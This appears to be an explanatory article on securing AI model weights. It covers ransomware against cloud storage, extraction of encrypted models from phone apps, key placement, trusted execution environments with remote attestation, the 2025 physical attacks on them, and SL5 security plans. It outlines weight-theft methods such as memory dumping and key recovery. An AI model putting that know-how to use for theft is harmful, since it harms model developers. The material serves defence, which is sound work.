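Halcyon knew of no way to recover the files without paying. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025) mentions one exception, for victims who had turned on versioning, which keeps the old version of a file when someone overwrites it. Versioning doesn't help if the stolen credentials can also delete old versions, so the developer should keep another copy in an account that those credentials can't reach.

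The developer can also configure the storage service to refuse encryption keys supplied with a request, if none of the developer's own programs send keys this way. An inference server needs to read model files but not write them. If its credentials are read-only, an intruder who steals them can't use them to overwrite the model.

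## Encrypted models on devices the user controls

In the examples so far, the developer or its cloud provider has run the machines that decrypt the weights. Other models run on the customer's own hardware, such as a face recognition model in a phone app, a language model included with a desktop program, or a model that a bank wants on its own servers. The program has to decrypt the weights on that hardware to use them, and the thief may be the device's owner.

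A thief who controls the device can run the program as often as they like and look at its memory. Limits on outgoing data don't matter, because the thief already has the machine. Authentication tags don't stop them from changing the weights, since they can also change the program that checks the tags. The administrator of a company server has this much control from the start. Phone owners usually have to break the operating system's restrictions first, by "rooting" an Android phone or "jailbreaking" an iPhone.

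### Models in 46,753 Android apps

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, made the first large study of how well apps protect their models. They downloaded 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and examined them automatically in three steps:

1. Unpack the app and search its code libraries for words that point to machine-learning software, such as "tensorflow".
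2. Look for model files by name and folder, ignoring anything of 8 KB or less.
3. Measure how random each file's bytes look, on a scale from 0 to 8. Encrypted files score close to 8, and unencrypted models typically score between 3.5 and 7.5.

"Mind Your Weight(s)" found 1,468 apps that contained models. Of these, 602 (41 per cent) left their models unencrypted, so anyone could get the weights by downloading the app and unpacking it. On Google Play, 26 per cent of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 59 and 66 per cent in two Chinese stores.

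The researchers tested the encrypted apps as a dishonest phone owner might. They ran each app on their own device with a widely available tool for observing programs, waited for it to use its model, and searched its memory for the decrypted weights. They tried 82 apps, got 29 to run their models, and recovered the models from 18 of those. The paper gives this success rate as 66 per cent, but 18 out of 29 is 62 per cent.

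Neither figure is a reliable estimate for encrypted apps in general, because the researchers gave priority to popular models and to apps that looked easy. Some of the other apps never ran their models because they required a local phone number or bank account, which would not stop a local thief. The researchers' effort is more informative than either figure. They allowed two hours per app and deliberately used simple methods, so a skilled thief could probably recover more.

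Extra layers of encryption didn't necessarily help. One loan app encrypted its models, packed them into a single file and encrypted that file again. The researchers still recovered the models, because the app had to undo every layer before it could use them.

App companies often buy the same model from the same supplier, so a single leak can affect many apps. The 18 recovered models appeared in 347 apps with the same protection. One encrypted model, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera, was in 81 apps. Someone who extracts it from any of them can test ways to fool it on their own computer.

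Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies, and five replied. One hadn't known its models could leak, and another was waiting for phones with hardware that could protect its models.

### Measurements since 2020

Later researchers have automated the extraction of models from apps. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a study of how to reconstruct models from compiled programs, cites earlier work in which a tool called DeMistify could run 82.73 per cent of the models it dealt with. Many of those models may never have been encrypted, so the figure isn't comparable with the 62 per cent.

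Some developers have made extraction harder. In a pilot test for *THEMIS* (2025), a method of watermarking models in apps, an earlier memory-extraction technique failed on nearly half of the encrypted models, partly because developers write their own decryption functions, which an automatic tool may not recognize. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for models on phones, likewise concludes that custom encryption and unusual file formats make theft considerably harder.

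*A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) found that developers had obfuscated (disguised the contents of) only 10.63 per cent of the models it studied in iPhone apps. Apple leaves many of its own models readable too. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (*Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, 2026) collected 1,137 models and related files from Apple's operating systems and found readable weights in 368 of them. The real number may be higher because their test of compiled models recognized only uncompressed 32-bit weights.

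Agyemang and colleagues also altered 16 bytes of one Apple model on a jailbroken virtual iPhone. This reversed the model's answer on seven of eight test inputs, and they saw no sign that the system checked the weights before using them. They suggest checking a hash of each file when it loads, which would detect the altered file unless the device's owner also disabled the check.

These studies measure different things from the 2020 survey, so they can't show whether the share of unprotected apps has fallen from 41 per cent.

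### Where the key is

The simplest design puts the key in the app. *Encrypt a model*, a help page for the Unity game engine, has sample code that encrypts a model with AES and decrypts it when the game loads. The developer supplies the key, and the page doesn't discuss where to keep it. If the key is in the game's code, every player receives it. Someone who copies only the model file gets ciphertext, but a determined player can search the code for the key or copy the weights after the game decrypts them.

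An app can also compute its key instead of storing it. MMGuard, one of the designs that Huang and colleagues survey, derives the key partly from the app's digital signature, so a model copied into another app gives useless answers. It worked on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to the model's startup time. The code that derives the key is still on the phone, where the owner can study or alter it.

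*Encryption and Real Time Decryption for protecting Machine Learning models* (Verma, 2021) proposes keeping the key on a server. The Android app sends an access token, receives the key and decrypts the model in memory. This keeps the key out of the downloaded app, and the developer can refuse to send it to a cancelled account. But a device owner with a valid account still receives the key, and the app needs a network connection whenever it fetches the key.

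Verma's published code has weaknesses that matter even if an attacker has only the encrypted file. It is supposed to use a 256-bit key made of 16 two-byte characters, but on Android the function that converts the text normally produces one byte per ordinary character, so the key is 128 bits long. That would still be enough if the key were random. The code also doesn't specify a mode for AES, which is a worse problem. Android then uses ECB, which encrypts each 16-byte block separately, so identical blocks of weights produce identical ciphertext. Unity's sample avoids this by using a new initialization vector for each file, but neither program adds an authentication tag.

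Decryption was also slow, at 12 to 19 MB per second on an eight-core phone. The largest model Verma tested was 23.9 MB and took 1.8 seconds to decrypt. At 15 MB per second, an 8 GB language model would take about nine minutes, so it would need a faster decryption program.

Commercial suppliers often check a licence before decrypting a model. Sun and colleagues report that Face++, a face recognition supplier, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline on any number of devices. It also charged $10,000 for a licence that allowed up to 10,000 devices to be activated online. Online activation lets the supplier count devices and notice unusual use. But many apps contained an unprotected licence file, which a thief could copy instead of attacking the encryption. The researchers found 60 cases in which different companies' apps shared a licence, including one licence used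 by twelve companies.

Since 2020, developers have been able to encrypt models for Core ML, Apple's software for running models on its devices, and let the operating system manage the key. The developer's tools encrypt the model before the app ships, and Apple's servers hold the key. The device fetches the key when the app first loads the model and can then work offline. The system decrypts the weights in memory, so no plaintext file appears on the disk. The owner of an ordinary iPhone can't easily get the decrypted weights, but a jailbreak removes some of the restrictions this design relies on. The models that Agyemang and colleagues examined belong to Apple's own systems, so their results don't show how well the encryption for developers resists extraction.

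The last option is secure hardware. If a chip protects the key but the decrypted weights go to an ordinary app, the device's owner can still read them from the app's memory. To protect the weights, the model must also run in the secure part of the processor. In 2020, Sun and colleagues considered this impractical for a whole model on a phone, because 54 per cent of the apps with models used the GPU, which secure code couldn't easily access.

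*TZ-LLM* (2025) protects a language model with Arm TrustZone, which divides a phone's processor into a normal and a secure part. *TZ-LLM* also gives the secure part access to the phone's AI accelerator. According to Huang and colleagues, the first token takes 5.2 to 28.3 per cent longer to appear with this protection, and later tokens take 1.3 to 4.9 per cent longer. They add that phones still lack a widely adopted system of this kind that developers can use without special work.

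Another approach reduces computation in the secure part by sending disguised weights to the ordinary GPU and correcting the results in the secure part. This can fail if the private model started from a public one. An attack called ArrowMatch recovered private weights by comparing the disguised weights with those of the public model.

| Where the key is | What a casual copier gets | What a determined owner has to do |
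|---|---|---|
| No encryption | The weights | Unpack the app |
| In the app | Ciphertext | Find the key, or the decrypted weights in memory |
| On the developer's server | Ciphertext | The same, with one valid account or licence |
| In the operating system | Ciphertext | Break the system's restrictions, then look in memory |
| In secure hardware, with the model in ordinary memory | Ciphertext | Read the decrypted weights; the key can stay where it is |
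| In secure hardware that also runs the model | Ciphertext | Defeat the hardware or the software inside it |

CryptoTensors attaches a policy to each file specifying who may have its key. It belongs in the third row when the file goes to a customer's server.

Some device owners can exploit a model without obtaining its weights. *SODA* (Atrey, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank app whose model chooses credit card offers. A customer could feed it invented personal details until they learned which ones produced the best offer. The bank can't enforce a limit on attempts on the customer's device. Atrey and colleagues built a detector that recognized such behaviour with 89 per cent accuracy in fewer than 50 queries, but they assumed that the customer couldn't inspect the app's memory.

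### Models that need a key to work

Another approach is to train the model so that it works properly only with a key. AprilPyone and Kiya (2021), in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps*, tested this on a network that sorts small images into ten classes. The key determines how the network shuffles its intermediate results, and the network learns to work with that order.

This reduced accuracy only slightly. The unprotected network was right 95.45 per cent of the time, and the protected versions scored between 94.83 and 95.39 per cent with the correct key. With a wrong key they scored about 10 per cent, no better than guessing. Earlier methods of this type, with keys of a reasonable size, reduced accuracy by two to three percentage points.

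This method is vulnerable because a nearly correct key gives nearly correct answers, whereas decrypting with an AES key that has one wrong bit produces only noise. A thief can therefore start with a random key, change it a little at a time and keep the changes that don't reduce accuracy. AprilPyone and Kiya tried this, assuming that the thief knew which layer used the key. When the shuffling was in the last group of layers, the estimated key gave 89.30 per cent accuracy, even though that version had the most possible keys. When the shuffling was in the first layer, the same attack reached only 20.17 per cent.

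Retraining the stolen network worked better. With 1,000 images, a fiftieth of the original training set, the first-layer version recovered to 69.42 per cent and the last-group version to 94.63 per cent.

Unlike an encrypted file, a model of this kind can stay in its protected form while it runs. But the device still needs the key for the model to give good answers, so the developer has to hide the key from the device's owner in one of the places already described. Changing the key also requires retraining the model.

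### One leak is enough

The case for encrypting models on users' devices is that most people who might copy a model won't spend two hours on it. Encryption takes the developer little effort and stops a company from taking a competitor's model simply by unpacking an app. It also lets the supplier enforce licences, since the software can require one before decrypting the model.

Encryption may also help the developer in court, though this is less certain. US trade-secret law protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and encryption is an obvious one. But it doesn't treat reverse engineering in itself as improper, so the developer would also want a licence that forbids it. US copyright law restricts breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, but it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights, because a training program produces them.

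The main objection to encrypting models on devices the user controls is that only one person has to extract the weights. Once that person posts them online, everyone else can download them, as happened with LLaMA. Giving each customer a different key doesn't prevent this, because the decrypted weights are the same for every customer.

How much this matters depends on the number of customers. Suppose that without encryption one customer in 100 would extract and publish the model, that encryption reduces this to one in 1,000, and that customers act independently. With 50 business customers, the chance of at least one leak falls from 39 to 5 per cent:

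1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39
1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

With a million phone owners, the expected number of leaks falls from 10,000 to 1,000, so a leak is practically certain either way. The developer of a popular app should therefore assume that its weights will become public if anyone is determined to get them. Encryption might still delay the leak, which is useful if the developer replaces the model every few months.

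A leaked copy is also less useful to a company that has to explain where its product came from, and a watermark can help prove the origin. The *THEMIS* method adds a watermark by changing selected weights. Huang and colleagues report that it worked on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play, but it reduced accuracy by up to 12.76 per cent when the developer had no labelled data. A thief may also be able to disrupt the watermark by converting the model to another format.

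## Releasing keys only to verified hardware

Encrypting the model file doesn't protect the decrypted weights in memory from whoever controls the server's operating system, such as an intruder, an employee of the cloud provider or a customer running the model on its own premises. A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware to block all of them from reading that memory. The developer can have its key service release the data key only to a machine that proves it has a TEE and is running approved software.

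### Trusted execution environments

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, lists three properties of a TEE: the operating system can't read the TEE's memory, debuggers can't look inside it, and the hardware can sign a statement of what software the TEE is running.

On a server processor, the TEE often contains a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a physical machine (the host), can normally read all of their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor features that block this access and encrypt the virtual machine's memory.

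Early TEEs covered only the CPU, so they were little help with large language models, which run mostly on GPUs. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) recounts that NVIDIA therefore added a confidential mode to its Hopper GPUs. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) calls one of these, the H100, the first GPU to support confidential computing. In this mode, the GPU stops the host from reading the memory that holds the weights. It also switches off its performance counters, because an observer might use them to infer what the GPU is doing (Nertney and Mandakolathur, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, 2025). The weights are still in plaintext inside the GPU, because it has to multiply by them.

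### From measurement to key

Before a machine can prove what it is running, it has to measure its software. As the virtual machine starts, the system hashes each component before running it and adds the hash to a running total:

new value = hash(old value ‖ hash(next component))

The final value depends on every component and their order, so changing even one line of the loading program changes it. Software can only add to this value, not overwrite it, so a malicious program can't make it match an approved program's value.

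The hardware puts the measurements in a report and signs it with a key that the host can't read. Checking such a report from a distance is called remote attestation. A key broker is a key service that releases keys on the basis of these reports. The exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The broker sends the virtual machine a random number.
2. The virtual machine generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and asks the hardware for a signed report that includes the measurements, the random number and the public key.
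3. The broker checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, and the measurements against its list of approved software.
4. If everything matches, the broker unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the public key from the report and sends it back.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the data key with the private key, which has never left its protected memory.

All of these messages pass through the host, which an intruder may control. The intruder can't read the data key without the private key. If they put their own public key into the report, the signature no longer matches, and if they send an old report, it contains the wrong random number.

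A thief can't use a stolen credential to obtain the key on their own laptop, even if an ordinary KMS would accept it, because the broker also requires the request to come from approved software running in a TEE. CryptoTensors files can carry the broker's policy in their headers.

### Loading the 140 GB model

On Hopper, NVIDIA's basic confidential mode gives each virtual machine only one GPU, but the model in the running example needs at least two H100s. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a second mode that gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server. In that mode, data travels between the GPUs unencrypted over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection. Someone who tapped the connection could read this traffic, though most of it would be intermediate results, not weights.

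The newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink as well. A full loading path on a Blackwell server looks like this:

1. The developer builds the inference software, computes its measurements and adds them to the broker's list. It uploads the 30 encrypted shards to ordinary cloud storage.
2. The host starts a confidential virtual machine. The GPU starts too, and accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
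3. The GPU driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a session key, which the host never sees.
4. The virtual machine collects signed reports from the processor and the GPU. A verification service compares both with known good values. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the company's own service for this.
5. The broker releases the key for this version of the model, and the virtual machine derives the 30 shard keys from it.
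6. The virtual machine fetches the shards through the host, which sees only ciphertext. It decrypts them in protected memory and checks the tags.
7. It encrypts the weights again, this time under the session key, and puts them in a part of memory that the host and the GPU can both read. NVIDIA calls this a bounce buffer.
8. The GPU copies the ciphertext, checks its tag and decrypts the weights into its own memory.
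9. The virtual machine erases the data keys and begins to answer requests.

The second round of encryption uses 256-bit AES-GCM, the cipher also used for many model files, so on a single processor core it might add roughly 25 seconds, about as long as the first decryption takes. Some Blackwell systems can avoid the bounce buffer by encrypting the connection in hardware, but the processor has to support this too.

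In principle, a GPU could attest to the broker by itself and receive the data key directly. The CPU would then only pass on ciphertext and wouldn't need a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this design as an option, but NVIDIA's current GPUs rely on a TEE in the CPU.

Companies already use confidential GPUs to put private models on other people's hardware. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and SpaceXAI, which use Blackwell GPUs to protect models on customers' premises.

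### Who the developer still has to trust

The developer no longer has to trust the host's operating system, the hypervisor, the storage service or the network between them. The remaining list is still fairly long:

| Trusted party | What a mistake or betrayal could allow |
|---|---|
| Processor maker (Intel or AMD) | Reading protected memory, or forging reports |
| GPU maker (NVIDIA) and its firmware | The same on the GPU |
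| Verification service | Approving a machine that should fail |
| Key broker, and anyone who can edit its policy | Sending the key to anyone |
| Whoever approves the measurements | Approving software that leaks the weights |
| Authors of that software, and the machines that build it | A flaw or hidden function inside the TEE |

One company may fill several of these roles. In NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, for example, products from the security company Fortanix handle both attestation and the release of keys. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a service that uses Intel to check attestation reports. If the processor is also Intel's, the developer relies on Intel both to make the hardware and to verify it.

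NVIDIA's part is hard for outsiders to check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an independent study of NVIDIA's confidential mode, describes the system as proprietary and very complex. The researchers found that the processor and GPU encrypt the contents of certain commands but not the data that organizes the command queue. They conclude that the system secures bulk data, which would include the weights, but not always the information that accompanies it.

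Developers have the most control over which measurements they approve. A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved program has a flaw that lets a customer take it over with a prompt, that customer is inside the TEE, where the weights are in plaintext. Inference software is large, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise leaving out every component the program doesn't need.

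When the developer and the host are different companies, each may suspect the other of adding something to the program. Publishing the source code doesn't rule this out, because the running program might not match it. The guide's best answer is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets the same bytes. Each company can then build the program itself and compare.

Old approvals are another weakness. If the developer fixes a serious flaw in version 5 of its inference software but leaves version 4 on the broker's list, an intruder who controls the host can start version 4, let it pass the broker's check and receive the key, and then exploit the flaw. The developer has to remove version 4's measurement from the list as soon as the servers have moved to version 5.

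Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the broker:

- **The cloud provider's own KMS** is the most convenient, but anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the policy and decrypt the weights without a TEE. The provider could in principle do this too.
- **A machine that the developer runs** removes the provider from the list, but the developer then has to build a secure key service and check the reports correctly, and both are difficult.
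- **Inside the TEE itself**, the key never leaves protected memory. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, though, so the key may be lost when the machine restarts.

One suggestion for especially dangerous models is to keep the broker offline except when a server needs to load the weights. An intruder with a stolen credential would then be unable to connect to the broker at any other time.

### How much slower the model runs

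Attestation happens once, when the server starts, so it doesn't delay individual answers. Most of the slowdown after that comes from encrypting the commands and data that pass between the CPU and GPU. The weights stay in GPU memory and don't need to be transferred again.

The best independent figures come from *Confidential LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Marcin Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich. In confidential mode, H100 GPUs produced 4 to 8 per cent fewer tokens per second, and the loss shrank as they handled more requests at once or longer inputs. The team also ran models of up to 70 billion parameters on Intel processors without a GPU, where TEEs reduced throughput by less than 10 per cent.

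NVIDIA's figures for its newer B300 GPUs are similar. When the company ran Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, output fell by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, depending on input length and the number of simultaneous requests. NVIDIA promises 98 per cent of normal performance in its headline, but the average of its 14 results is closer to 96. It also says it measured the delay before the first token, but doesn't include that in its table of results.

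A developer with 100 busy servers would therefore need about four more, a small expense for protecting a valuable model. Engineers may object more to losing debugging tools, since they can't inspect a confidential machine when something goes wrong. NVIDIA offers a development mode that leaves performance counters on, and the broker should refuse to release real weights to a machine in that mode.

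### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs). The attacker had to control the host's software, open the server, and fit a small device to the connection between the processor and its memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000.

| Attack | Protection affected | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Protected data on Intel; false attestation on AMD |
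| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | A key that signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Signing keys, which also allowed false claims about NVIDIA GPUs |

SGX is an older Intel design that protects a single program instead of a virtual machine. DDR5 is the newer type of memory, so TEE.fail affected current servers.

Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all exclude physical attacks of this kind from what their TEEs are meant to stop. Intel and AMD said the findings didn't change this, and NVIDIA pointed to physical security in the data centre. NVIDIA does promise in its documentation to protect against "basic" physical attacks, such as tapping the connection to the GPU, but not against sophisticated ones.

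An attacker who steals a signing key can do more damage than one who opens a single server. They can sign a false report that an ordinary computer is a TEE running approved software, and a broker that accepts any genuine Intel processor would then send that computer the data key. The attacker could take the signing key from a processor they bought, so they wouldn't need to touch the developer's servers.

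The main objection to confidential computing is that it is meant to spare the developer from having to trust the machine's operator, yet the operator can open the case more easily than anyone else. If a customer has the server in its own building and wants the weights badly enough, a TEE may only increase the cost of stealing them by the price of some equipment and a skilled engineer.

Defenders of TEEs reply that the protection still works against most intruders, who come in over the network and never get near the hardware. A developer can also add locked racks, cameras and rules against working alone, so that a thief has to get past physical security as well as the chip. The broker can accept only processors on the developer's list, instead of every genuine one, so that an attacker can't use a signing key from a machine bought elsewhere.

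The reply is convincing for a well-guarded data centre but much weaker for a server on a hostile customer's premises. A developer who sends a model to such a customer should expect the TEE to delay theft and make it more expensive. The developer should keep any model whose theft would be a disaster on its own premises.

Other physical attacks may work without opening the server. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US think tank IAPS, warns that AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, in which someone measures a chip's power use or radio emissions to infer its secrets. Independent researchers have trouble checking how well the hardware is defended because the designs aren't public.

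### Plans for defending against states

RAND's scale calls for confidential computing from SL4 upwards. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list RAND's requirements for it at these levels: the TEE must include protection against physical attacks, the key must originate and stay inside the TEE, and the code must be fixed in advance, audited and signed. Given the 2025 attacks, the processors in the table don't meet the requirement for physical protection by themselves.

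SL5 requires more. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft that reached a wider audience in May, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years. Thiergart and Tzfati's group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

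Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building. Only signed and tested code could run there, so researchers couldn't type commands into a live session. Like RAND, they would use hardware to cap outgoing data, but they haven't yet set the caps.

The draft also identifies gaps in current GPUs. On Blackwell, the CPU's TEE helps isolate the GPU's memory and verify its code, so an attacker who compromises the CPU also weakens the GPU's protection. The draft calls for accelerators that can shut out the host without the CPU's help and that resist tampering wherever weights are in plaintext.

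An intruder might also combine approved operations to do something nobody approved. For example, one operation might copy a block of memory and another might send a block of results, and each is harmless unless someone runs them in the wrong order. The draft suggests having the firmware enforce an approved sequence, as Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does, or merging small operations into larger ones that reviewers can check as a whole. It leaves open whether either approach would work for everything researchers do with a model, and whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

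RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is less ambitious in scope, proposing SL5 buildings that run finished models but don't train new ones. RAND divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the design of the most critical components does what it should.

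RAND says that developers could build such centres now with proven technology, but they would need limited connectivity, software that rarely changes and very restricted physical access. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency services and pilot projects, and suggests starting with detailed designs and prototypes. A popular chatbot would be hard to run under these limits.

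### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need for plaintext. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers to produce an encrypted result, which someone with the key can decrypt to get the correct answer. An intruder who read the server's entire memory would find only ciphertext, and the developer wouldn't have to trust a chip maker to keep the weights secret.

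It is far too slow. Zhu and colleagues cite work in which a fully encrypted model of about 100 million parameters needed several minutes for each forward pass, the calculation that produces one token. The 140 GB model has 700 times as many parameters. If the time grows in proportion, and "several" means three, then one token would take

3 minutes × 700 = 2,100 minutes = 35 hours

and a 100-token answer nearly five months. This is only a rough estimate, and methods are improving, but a speedup of a thousandfold would still leave a wait of about two minutes per token.

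Homomorphic encryption schemes handle addition and multiplication well but not the other functions in a language model, such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Programs have to approximate those functions with long chains of additions and multiplications. Also, if the weights are encrypted under the developer's key, the answers will be too, so someone who holds that key would have to decrypt every answer before the customer could read it.
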